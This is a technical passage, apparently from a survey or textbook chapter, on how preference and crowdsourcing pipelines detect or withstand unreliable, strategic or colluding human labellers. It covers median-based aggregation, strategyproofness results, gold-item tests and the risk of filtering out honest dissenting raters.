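Huang and colleagues tested the procedure on two datasets, each with several judgements per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 annotators. The other dataset has 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated all judgements in the same position in the record as if they came from one person. This gave six "annotators" in place of the roughly 1,000 real ones. The six had different scoring patterns, but their reliabilities don't measure how reliable any individual was.

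They trained two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with DPO and two similar methods, and measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models. Results were better than with ordinary training in 32 of 36 comparisons and worse in 4, and 15 of the improvements were statistically significant. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref. The middle column adjusts for answer length.

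| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO with the full procedure | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| Without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Without agreement weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the reliability estimates, which also change which pairs remain in the data. On MultiPref, they raise the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and the procedure drops ties. Some of the improvement could therefore come from discarding disputed pairs, regardless of who labelled them. Dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about helped less, with 45.2% on Arena-Hard.

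The reliabilities are also a poor basis for accusing anyone. They average 0.65 on MultiPref, and Huang and colleagues found that most annotators below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs.

### One reward per labeller

A third defence is to fit a separate reward for each labeller and take the median of the results. Suppose four labellers' choices give weights of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for citing sources. The table shows the results for different values of a fifth labeller's weight. The third column assumes that all five labellers made the same number of comparisons about sources and that the developer fitted one weight to their pooled choices.

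| Fifth labeller's weight | Mean of the five weights | Weight from pooled choices | Median of the five weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| −10 | −1.16 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| −100 | −19.16 | 0.37 | 1.0 |

At a weight of −10, the mean is negative, so one person out of five has taught the chatbot to avoid sources. The median stays at 1.0, and even a very large positive weight from that person would raise it only to 1.1.

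Pooling limits the damage too, because each choice counts once, however strongly the labeller feels. But if the labeller at −10 made half of all the comparisons about sources, the pooled weight would fall to −0.53. The median counts each labeller once, so a labeller gains no extra influence by working faster, but can gain it by opening several accounts.

A labeller can easily produce an extreme weight, because the weight is estimated from choices and the labeller never has to state a number. If a labeller never chooses an answer with sources, the estimated weight on sources is minus infinity unless the software sets a limit. Honest labellers can also produce extremes by chance. Someone who prefers answers with sources 75% of the time has a 6% chance of choosing them in all of ten comparisons, which gives an estimate of plus infinity.

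### How one strategic labeller can ruin the result

Kleine Buening and colleagues study labellers who misreport their preferences to get a chatbot that suits them better. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can benefit from answering untruthfully, whatever the others do. The goal is to maximise *welfare*, the average reward across labellers according to their true preferences.

They show that Pessimistic Social Welfare, which estimates each labeller's reward separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the total, is not strategyproof. The following example has the same structure as their proof. Answer A scores 10 for accuracy. Answer B scores 0 for accuracy, 0.1 for formality and 10 for emojis. Four labellers give accuracy a weight of 1, and a fifth gives formality a weight of 1. All other weights are 0.

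If everyone is truthful, A wins with a total reward of 40 against 0.1 for B. Suppose the fifth labeller instead answers as if only emojis mattered, with a weight of 5. B then wins with an apparent total of 50, and the true total falls from 40 to 0.1. The fifth labeller loses nothing by lying, because emojis make no difference to them.

A coordinate-wise median of the labellers' weights stops this attack. The five reported weights for emojis are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, so the median is 0 and A wins. But the median weight for formality is also 0, so the fifth labeller's real preference has no effect either.

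### The price of full protection

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers, every strategyproof method can produce welfare as low as 1/k of the best possible, even with unlimited data.

Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1. They share a second choice, which each values at 0.99, and each values all the remaining answers at almost nothing. The second choice has a total value of 4.95, and each favourite has a total of about 1. A method that always follows one labeller is strategyproof, but it picks that labeller's favourite and gets about a fifth of the best total.

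The proof treats the training method as a voting rule in which labellers are voters and answers are candidates. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule without randomness that can select at least three candidates must always follow the same voter. A rule that only chooses between two fixed candidates can also be strategyproof, but it fails when everyone dislikes both. Strategyproof rules that use chance are mixtures of these two kinds, and when there are many candidates, such a mixture rarely selects the one that all voters rank second.

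This is a worst case, and results on ordinary data may be better. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a strategyproof rule that follows a randomly chosen labeller. They prove that its loss has no limit when a few people feel strongly about something that most people weakly oppose. But on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. They also show that ordinary pooled training becomes strategyproof as random error disappears from labellers' choices, because each choice is then a plain vote whose strength nobody can exaggerate.

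### The pessimistic median, step by step

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, which lets it avoid the 1/k limit under extra assumptions:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each labeller's comparisons separately. This gives one list of feature weights per labeller.
2. Draw a confidence region around each list. The region is narrow for features on which the labeller has made many informative comparisons.
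3. Choose one list from each region and take the coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each *policy*, or way of answering prompts, by its expected reward under the least favourable median in the set.
5. Select the policy with the highest of these cautious scores.

With weights of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −10, each uncertain by ±0.3, the plausible medians range from 0.7 to 1.3. All are positive, so the method selects the policy that cites sources most. If the uncertainty were ±1.2, the medians would range from −0.2 to 2.2. Either citing more sources or avoiding them might then be harmful, so the cautious choice would be a neutral policy.

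The most a labeller can gain by misreporting is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Quadrupling n halves this maximum.

The method outputs a policy and does not identify dishonest labellers. An analyst could compute robust z-scores from the weights in step 1, and −10 would be far beyond any usual cutoff. But the labeller with that weight might be a saboteur, a newcomer with few comparisons, or someone who sincerely dislikes citations.

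### What the pessimistic median assumes

The guarantees require rewards to be linear in known features that are the same for every labeller. If each labeller's reward came from a separately trained neural network, the same internal weight could play a different role in each network, so its median across labellers would be meaningless. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

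They also require enough data from each labeller, covering every policy that a misreport could bring about. Otherwise, estimation errors can shift the median and make lying worthwhile. The bound on welfare loss includes a term proportional to k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, d the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeller. Doubling the number of labellers therefore requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep this term constant. Public datasets have far too few comparisons per labeller. HelpSteer3-Preference has only about 20 to 30, while Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model.

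The *hyperrectangle condition* holds when policies can set the average level of each feature independently, so that the achievable averages form a box. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. Labellers in effect vote on each feature separately, and a labeller who votes falsely can only move that feature away from what they want.

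If features trade off against each other, a rater can benefit from lying. Suppose the only available answers are A, which scores 0.5 for both accuracy and friendliness, and B, which scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness.

| Labeller | Weight for accuracy | Weight for friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1 |

The median weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so A wins by 0.50 to 0.45. The first labeller prefers B, valuing it at 0.75 and A at 0.70. If this labeller pretends not to care about friendliness, the median weight on friendliness falls to 0.2 and B wins by 0.45 to 0.40.

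The welfare guarantee also depends on the median approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows. The proof includes this claim for a broad class of distributions, but the claim is false for skewed ones. If 60% of labellers give citing sources a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many labellers there are. The method then leads to answers without sources, even though citing them would give a higher total reward.

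### Inconsistency as a diagnostic

If a labeller is asked the same question twice, the organiser can compare their two answers without relying on other labellers, so other bad labellers can't distort the result. For preference comparisons, the organiser can also swap the order of the two responses the second time. A labeller who always picks the first response will then contradict themselves every time.

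Honest labellers sometimes contradict themselves when they see the same comparison twice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest labeller gives different answers 39% of the time if the reward difference is 1, and 9% of the time if it is 3. A random clicker does so 50% of the time. Repeated comparisons are therefore best at detecting random clickers when one answer in the pair is clearly better.

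Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such contradictions in two datasets of human scores. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The overall inconsistency rate reported for PluriHarms, 36%, is too high as a measure of error because it includes pairs in which one prompt really was more harmful.

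Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases ratings towards leniency, but they leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may arise simply because someone who rates every prompt 100 is both perfectly consistent and as strict as possible.

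They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so an organiser can't use them to screen for it in advance. Consistency doesn't prove that a labeller is reliable, either. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", or who inverts every answer, can pass every repeat test.

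## When half or more of the sources are bad

The methods described so far work best when honest sources outnumber any group of bad ones that agree with each other. Otherwise, the organiser may not be able to tell from the ratings alone which group is honest, and has to add outside information.

### Two groups with equal claims

Suppose six raters score four chatbot answers out of 100.

| Raters | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
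|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 80 |

Raters 1 to 3 may be honest while the others have agreed to favour the worst answers, or it may be the other way round. The table is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the table must give the same result in both, and that result is wrong in at least one of them. Robust z-scores don't help, because the median for answer A is 50 and every rater is 30 points from it, so all six z-scores are 0.67 or −0.67.

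Close agreement within a group wouldn't identify the honest raters either. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, point out that bad raters can copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but apply it to the items in a shuffled order. The copies then agree with each other as well as the honest raters do. If only a third of the raters are honest, the rest can form two such groups, each as large as the honest one.

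A bad majority that doesn't coordinate is easier to deal with. If 80 of 100 labellers click at random and the other 20 are honest and right 80% of the time, two honest labellers agree on 68% of yes/no items and all other pairs on 50%. With enough shared items, the honest labellers stand out as the only group that agrees more often than chance. This is why the P.910 correlation rule could find shuffled viewers who were in the majority. But the analyst has to assume that the bad sources don't also agree with each other more often than chance.

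### Bad majorities on single items

Bad sources can be a minority of the pool and still outvote the honest ones on some items. If 30% of a large pool is bad and each item gets five raters at random, the probability that at least three of the five are bad is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16%.

| Bad share of the pool | Bad majority among 3 raters | Among 5 | Among 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
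| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

Bad raters can form a majority on more items by opening extra accounts. If 10 of 100 people are bad and each item has five raters, the bad raters form a majority on under 1% of items. If each of the ten opens five accounts, they control 50 of 140 accounts and form a majority on about a quarter of the items.

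Uneven assignment has a similar effect. Suppose 30 of 200 raters are bad, and 24 of those 30 work on a night shift of 40 people. Only 15% of the whole pool is bad, but 60% of the raters are bad on items that the night shift rates.

A pool split into two shifts that share almost no items fails Ma and Olshevsky's condition for estimating labellers' skills. The condition applies to the network that links labellers who share items. For any two non-overlapping groups in that network, at least one must have a member with 2F + 1 or more links outside the group, where F is the largest number of bad labellers linked to any one labeller.

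Guo and Kong (2025), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, find the best rule for combining reports on a single yes/no question when the organiser has no record of the experts' past answers. If k experts are bad and the loss is the absolute error, the rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. The worst-case loss added by bad experts grows in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is the share of experts who are bad. That ratio is 0.125 when γ is 10% and 2 when it is 40%. The result holds only up to a limit on γ that depends on how informative the honest reports are. If half the experts were bad, the rule would discard every report.

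The majority can also be wrong when people answer honestly. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) cites a study in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly believed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

### A few judgements by the organiser

In the example with six raters, the organiser could decide which group to trust by scoring answer A personally. A score near 80 would support raters 1 to 3, and a score near 20 would support the others. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a modest number of such judgements is enough even when the pool is very large and most of the raters are bad.

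In the basic setting, n raters evaluate n items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least a share α of the raters are reliable, meaning their errors are independent and their ratings match the organiser's on average. The other raters can coordinate and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. Each rater scores up to k random items. The organiser scores k₀ random items after the raters have finished, so the bad raters can't adapt to those scores. The aim is to select the best share β of the items, such as the best fifth of a set of chatbot answers.

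The guarantee is that, with at least 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the true best items. It requires

- k to be at least a constant times 1/(βα³ε⁴), and
- k₀ to be at least a constant times log(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

The number of raters and items doesn't appear in either formula.

| Change | Organiser's judgements | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|
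| Twice as many raters and items | Same | Same |
| Half the permitted error ε | Slightly over 4 times | 16 times |
| Half the reliable share α | Slightly more | 8 times |
| Half the selected share β | Slightly over 2 times | 2 times |

The algorithm relies on the reliable raters agreeing about which items are best. They therefore form a cluster containing at least a share α of the pool, and at most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If α is 30%, the organiser has at most three clusters to check. But two raters in a large pool rarely have any items in common, so the algorithm can't find the clusters by comparing raters directly. It works as follows:

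1. For each rater, fill in a complete list of that rater's probable favourites, containing a share β of all items. Choose the lists to fit the observed ratings as well as possible, while limiting how many different patterns they can follow.
2. Score each list by the organiser's ratings of the items on it.
3. Keep the highest-scoring lists, as many as there are reliable raters, and average them. This gives each item a number between 0 and 1.
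4. Use these numbers as probabilities to draw a definite set of items. Redraw until the set does well enough on a second sample of the organiser's ratings.

Step 1 is a *low-rank matrix completion*, which fills in a table by assuming that a few patterns explain most of it. The fixed list length stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the items when honest raters give them to only a tenth.

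The guarantee is far from practical. The theorem doesn't give the constants, but if both were 1, then α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1 would require about 2,400 judgements from the organiser and 780,000 ratings from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues expect that the number of ratings can be reduced. They suggest a formula that would give about 460 per rater here, again with a constant of 1, but they have not proved it.

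The theorem also covers reliable raters who are harsher than the organiser, provided they put the items in roughly the same order. But if the reliable raters can tell good items from bad ones only 60% of the time, the guaranteed error is three times as large as for raters who match the organiser on average. Reducing it to the original level takes 81 times as many ratings from each rater.

This algorithm selects good items and doesn't name the bad raters. Zeng and Shen's method for yes/no labels does remove individual workers. Suppose that a share α of workers are honest and each mislabels any item with probability at most η. On average, the largest share of workers who can give the same wrong label is then

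1 − (1 − η)α.

If 40% of workers are honest (α) and 2% of those get an item wrong (η), up to about 61% of all workers could agree on a wrong label. So when more than 61% of a large random sample agree on a label, some of them must be honest workers who are right, and the label is correct. To allow for chance, the algorithm requires 90% agreement in this case. When agreement is lower, a trusted expert labels the item, and the algorithm removes every worker who got it wrong.

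The number of expert labels doesn't grow with the number of items, and it is roughly proportional to 1/α if honest workers never make mistakes. However, the guarantee requires η to be below α/16, which is 2.5% when α is 40%. Labellers with 80% accuracy are far outside this range.

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the honest share of raters can be in principle. If each rater labels r random yes/no items, honest raters have an error rate of p, and a fixed number of items have verified labels, the honest share only has to exceed 1/(2 − 2p)^r. For ten items per rater, this threshold is 1/1,024 if honest raters make no errors and about 1/110 if they are 80% accurate. At or below the threshold, bad raters can make every combination of answers equally common, so the answers contain no information about the correct labels.

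The drawback is the number of raters required, which is on the order of n^r for n items and r labels per rater. With 1,000 items and only two labels from each rater, that is about a million raters, over a quarter of whom must be honest.

### A short list with one right answer

An analyst without any trusted judgements can still narrow the possibilities to a few. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies *list-decodable* estimation, in which the method returns several answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth.

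Suppose an item's scores form three equal groups centred on 30, 55 and 80, and at least 30% of the ratings are honest. The honest ratings could be any of these groups, so the analyst reports all three centres. The median of the pool would be about 55, which is 25 points off if the honest ratings are in either of the other groups.

We can then use trusted data to pick an answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the amount needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. In the example, suppose trusted raters' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the true value is 80. A single trusted score is closest to a wrong candidate 11% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the average of three.

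A long list of candidate values is of little use on a single scale, because an analyst could write one without any ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, eleven values spaced 10 points apart always include one within 5 points of the truth. With five attributes, the same grid has 161,051 combinations, so it is much harder to keep the list short.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, measure how much accuracy a longer list can buy. They assume normal honest data with a standard deviation of 1 on every attribute and no correlation between attributes. Earlier methods return about 1/α candidates, and the best of these can be more than a standard deviation away from the truth. To reduce the error to ε, the list needs about

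exp(C × log²(1/α)/ε²)

candidates, where C is a constant. This length doesn't depend on the number of attributes, but halving ε raises it to the fourth power, so a list of 10 would become a list of 10,000. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can do much better.

### How many gold items are enough

Organisers often get their outside information from gold items. Suppose an organiser wants to tell a labeller with 80% accuracy from a random clicker on yes/no items. The table, calculated from the binomial distribution, gives the smallest test that keeps both kinds of mistake within the stated limits.

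| Honest labellers who fail, at most | Clickers who pass, at most | Gold items | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19 | 13 |
| 5% | 5% | 28 | 19 |
| 1% | 5% | 37 | 24 |
| 1% | 1% | 52 | 35 |

That many gold items is a lot for a labeller who does little work. HelpSteer3-Preference has 20 to 30 comparisons per person, so a 28-item test would roughly double the workload. Items with more options shorten the test, because someone clicking at random is right less often. With four options per item, a test of nine gold items with a pass mark of five keeps both error rates below 5%.

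The right answers on the gold items should be evenly balanced, so that someone who gives the same answer every time fails.

Many real tests are much weaker. *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016) had online workers assess tissue images. They began with a quiz of five test images and had to maintain at least 60% accuracy on test images throughout. On yes/no questions, half of workers answering at random would get three or more out of five right.

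Gold items can also measure a rater's severity, and fewer are needed. Ratings alone can't reveal severity in absolute terms, because a pool in which everyone is 5 points too harsh looks just like a fair pool rating worse items. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculate how many of a rater's fixed total of items should be gold to make the pooled estimates most accurate. If the analyst uses only the gold items to correct for severity, the best number is close to the square root of the total, for example 9 out of 100. If the analyst also estimates each rater's scatter, the best number is about 15 out of 100.

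If the analyst instead estimates severity from gold and ordinary items together, one gold item per worker can be enough in a large pool. But this assumes that the model correctly describes how everyone behaves, and coordinated raters can exploit that assumption.

### When sources recognise the gold items

Gold items are useful only if sources treat them like any other item. A source that recognises them can answer them carefully, click at random on everything else, and pass every test.

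Workers can sometimes identify gold items because they are repeated. Suppose each worker receives 10 items from a gold set of 50, and 90 from 100,000 ordinary items. Two workers who compare their items will have an average of 2 gold items in common, but only 0.08 ordinary ones, so an item that both have seen is gold about 96% of the time. With a gold set of 1,000, this drops to 55%, but a larger group of workers could still work out which items keep coming back.

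Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system of this kind, in which workers share information through a browser plug-in and a server. They report that it withstands various forms of randomisation and gold items generated by software. In their experiments, workers spent more time on the items it flagged but didn't neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work rose, though people who set out to cheat might behave differently.

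The usual defences are rotation and blind insertion. Rotation means replacing gold items regularly and never showing a worker the same one twice. *SemStyle* (2018), a study of image captions, used a platform with this rule, so the size of the gold set limited how many tasks each worker could do. The researchers enlarged the set by adding items on which all three annotators agreed. This is risky in a pool with many bad sources, because a coordinated group can get its own wrong answers accepted as gold.

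Blind insertion means mixing gold items with ordinary ones so that raters can't tell them apart. In the tissue-image study, every group of five images after the opening quiz included one hidden test image.

Organisers can also create test items without knowing any right answers. *QAScore* (2022), a study of automatically generated questions, gave raters 20 questions at a time, of which 9 were controls. Some controls repeated an earlier question to test consistency, and others were deliberately bad questions that a careful rater should score lower. This method also works for matters of taste, but the controls made up 45% of the raters' work in this study.

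A safer approach is to choose the test items after a source has submitted its ratings. The organiser picks some of the rated items at random and judges them independently. The source can't recognise test items that the organiser hasn't chosen yet. Each audit takes expert time, but this approach also avoids the problem of language models that have seen published gold items during training.

### Checking which case applies

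The organiser can begin by measuring how often each pair of sources agrees on the items they share, then look for groups that agree more often than chance would explain.

| Pattern of agreement | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| One large group agrees, and the rest agree with nobody | Honest sources plus careless ones | Judge a few items to confirm, then compare everyone with the group |
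| Two or more groups agree internally but not with each other | The ratings can't show which group is right | Judge items on which the groups differ |
| Nearly everyone agrees | Honest sources, or an error they share | Judge a random sample of items |
| No group agrees more than chance | Random answers or very unclear items | Test the sources on gold items |

Choosing between two groups doesn't take much expert time. Suppose the honest group is right 90% of the time on yes/no items where the groups' majority votes differ. If the organiser judges five of these items, chosen at random, and trusts the group that is right more often, they will pick the honest group 99% of the time. If each group is right about half the time on a longer test, neither deserves much trust.

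Near-identical answers can be a sign of copying or of one person using several accounts. Two honest labellers with 80% accuracy and independent errors agree on about 68 of 100 yes/no items, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Among the almost 500,000 pairs in a pool of 1,000 such labellers, fewer than one pair should agree on 91 or more items by chance. This threshold depends on how hard the items are, because honest labellers agree on nearly all easy ones.

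Identical wrong answers on gold items are better evidence. If an item has four options and the three wrong ones are equally tempting, two independent labellers with 80% accuracy give the same wrong answer only about 1.3% of the time. On 50 gold items, fewer than one such pair in a million would share eight or more wrong answers. The organiser should first leave out items like the Philadelphia question, on which many honest people make the same mistake.

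Information about where sources come from can reveal connections between them before anyone compares ratings. Accounts may share a device, payment details or a registration date. Human raters may have had the same supervisor, and LLM judges may share a base model, a prompt or a parser. None of this proves bad intent, since people with the same training can honestly make the same mistakes. The organiser can limit the risk without deciding who is at fault by letting only one source from each origin rate each item. If an item has five raters, a group with a common origin then has only one of the five votes, however many accounts it has.

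## Telling unreliable raters from honest dissenters

Every method based on distance from the centre counts disagreement as evidence that a rater is unreliable. This is reasonable when items have right answers and most raters can find them. But when the question is whether a joke is offensive, a rater far from the median may hold a minority view or know more than the others.

Informed raters can often disagree with a crowd. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), safety experts labelled the 350 conversations in DICES-350, and the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. Most of these were conversations that the expert labelled "unsafe" and the crowd labelled "safe" (30% of all conversations). An expert who joined the crowd anonymously would probably look like an unusually harsh rater. The experts also define the rating guidelines, so their labels may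 reflect what a company's policy forbids rather than what the public finds harmful.

### An honest minority beyond the cutoff

Suppose 100 careful raters score the harmfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and the analyst computes each rater's median residual. The medians of 85 raters are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 4 points. The other 15 raters belong to a community that the answers often insult, and their medians have the same spread around 20.

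The median of all 100 residuals is then about 0.9 and the scaled MAD is 5.0, so a cutoff of 3 puts the upper limit at 15.9 points. The rule flags about 13 of the 15 dissenters and almost none of the others. If the majority scores an answer at 40 and the minority scores it at 60, removing the flagged raters lowers the average from 43 to 40.5, which eliminates most of the minority's influence. The z-scores would be the same if the 15 had given these ratings because they misread the instructions, since the calculation uses only the ratings.

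The rule flags the largest share of dissenters when they are a small minority. If the same dissenters made up 30% of the pool, they would inflate the MAD so much that the rule would flag only about one in seven of them.

### CrowdTruth

Some scoring methods try not to penalise raters for disagreeing about unclear items. The best known is CrowdTruth, which Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) describe in *CrowdTruth 2.0*. It gives each item a clarity score, which is the average similarity between its raters' answers. A rater's quality is their average similarity to each of the other raters, multiplied by their average similarity to the other raters' combined answer. Because clear items count more towards a rater's quality and good raters count more towards an item's clarity, the software starts with every score at 1 and recomputes them until they settle. It also scores the clarity of each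 answer option.

When raters choose a single option, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives an example in which 19 workers choose A and one chooses B. In the first round of the calculation, the item's clarity is 0.90, so the lone worker's average similarity of 0 to the others counts heavily. If the 20 workers had split evenly, the clarity would be 0.47, and each worker's average similarity to the others would also be 0.47.

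This discount helps when opinion is evenly divided, but does little for a small minority. If the same three raters always side against the other 17, each item's clarity is still 0.73. Each of the three matches 11% of the other raters, compared with 84% for someone in the majority. Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between workers can reveal communities of thought, but averaging over the whole pool hides a community this small. The analyst would have to compare individual pairs of raters to see that the three always agree with each other.

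*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) describes the aim as finding workers who constantly disagree, not penalising disagreement with the majority. But if every item in a set divides the pool 17 to 3, finding constant disagreement is the same as penalising disagreement with the majority. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) found that CrowdTruth could remove spammers from yes/no judgements of toxicity, but the analyst had to choose the threshold by inspecting the data.

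### A test with marked spammers

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether such methods remove spammers or dissenters. They needed data with individual ratings and known spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered had both. One was DICES-350, which uses a three-point scale and whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 annotators as unreliable. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 of whom were marked as spammers. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) describe the survey in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of the survey's questions, which asked about the workers' own opinions and experiences on seven-point scales.

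They ranked the annotators by MACE's competence score, by CrowdTruth's quality score and by average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators one by one and compared the results with those from removing annotators at random.

Honest people make up 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey's workers, so removing nobody classifies those shares correctly. Removing people improves accuracy only if more than half of them are spammers. On DICES, MACE and kappa improved accuracy when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and were most accurate at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody as it removed more annotators. In the survey, no method was ever more accurate than removing nobody, so spammers never outnumbered honest workers among those removed.

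Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average rating after filtering with the average from the unmarked annotators. The difference between the two averages eventually grew under every method. In the survey it changed little until 5% of workers had been removed, while on DICES it grew fastest with CrowdTruth. The three methods also generally reduced the variety of answers to each item, CrowdTruth most of all. Removing random clickers would also reduce variety, but the growing difference suggests that the methods were removing honest opinions.

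They advise using such methods to remove fewer than 5% of annotators. That protects dissenters but leaves most of the spam in place. Five per cent is six annotators in DICES and ten in the survey, so even a perfect ranking would leave 13 of the 19 marked spammers in DICES and 30 of the 40 in the survey.

### Spammers who look ordinary

Most of the annotators marked as spammers had scores and answer patterns well within the range of honest annotators. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, which made them less random than honest annotators.

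This result partly reflects how the spammers were identified. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Constant answers therefore stand out partly by definition, while a fast worker's labels need not look unusual. In the survey, Huang, Fleisig and Klein judged workers by their free-text answers, which exposed people whose ratings alone would have passed. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators marked as spammers may have been honest.

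Simulating spammers avoids this problem, because the researchers know exactly how the spammers behave. Fleisig and colleagues ran one test with simulated annotators who answered at random and another with ones who always gave the dataset's most common answer.

| Simulated spammers | DICES-350 | Worker survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All three methods work, kappa best | All three methods work |
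| Always the most common answer | MACE finds them all; CrowdTruth and kappa fail | All three methods fail |

MACE failed in the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions. It treated that answer as correct, which made the spammers look perfectly competent.

Fleisig and colleagues did not test a rule based on the median and the MAD. Such a rule would probably also miss someone who always gives the most common answer, because that answer is usually at or near the median. Their procedure is harsher than a cutoff in one respect, because it removes a set number of people even if nobody is unusual. A separate check of how much each rater's own answers vary can catch people who always give the same answer, as long as a careful rater's answers would vary.

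### The case for filtering

Keeping every rater has drawbacks too. Suppose 60% of honest raters call a conversation unsafe, and spammers always answer "safe". If spammers are 15% of the pool, the share of "unsafe" votes falls to 51%. At 19%, it falls to 48.6% and the majority verdict changes to "safe".

When a question has a right answer, a rater who misses it has made an error rather than expressed a different perspective. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that labelling tasks lie on a spectrum of subjectivity, and that researchers should decide whether to treat disagreement as noise or as information based on where a task falls. Many tasks fall in between. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) calls these partially subjective, because the task limits the range of valid answers without reducing it to one. It also notes that bad faith is hard to detect when many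 answers are valid.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) found that some of what had looked like honest variation in labels was error. Its annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label, then judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. After these checks, far more items had a single accepted label than before.

### Four checks on a distant rater

An analyst can check for evidence other than distance from the pool's median. The table compares four such checks with the ordinary distance rule for a careful dissenter and two kinds of lazy clicker.

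| Check | Careful dissenter | Random clicker | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pool's median | Flagged | Flagged | Often missed |
| Repeated items | Mostly consistent | Inconsistent | Perfectly consistent |
| Attention checks and timing | Passes | Fails most checks, usually fast | Fails if the right answers vary, usually fast |
| Deviations on related items | Steady shift | No pattern | Depends on the item's median |
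| Distance from the group's median | Passes if the group shares the view | Flagged | Often missed |

To judge a rater by their consistency on repeated items, an analyst needs to know how often careful people repeat their own labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 items from four language tasks twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same label 74% of the time, only slightly more often than two different workers agreed (67%). The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so consistency on ordinary items should be higher. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators each labelled 80 hidden repeats and gave the same label as before on 61 (76%) and 67 (84%) of them.

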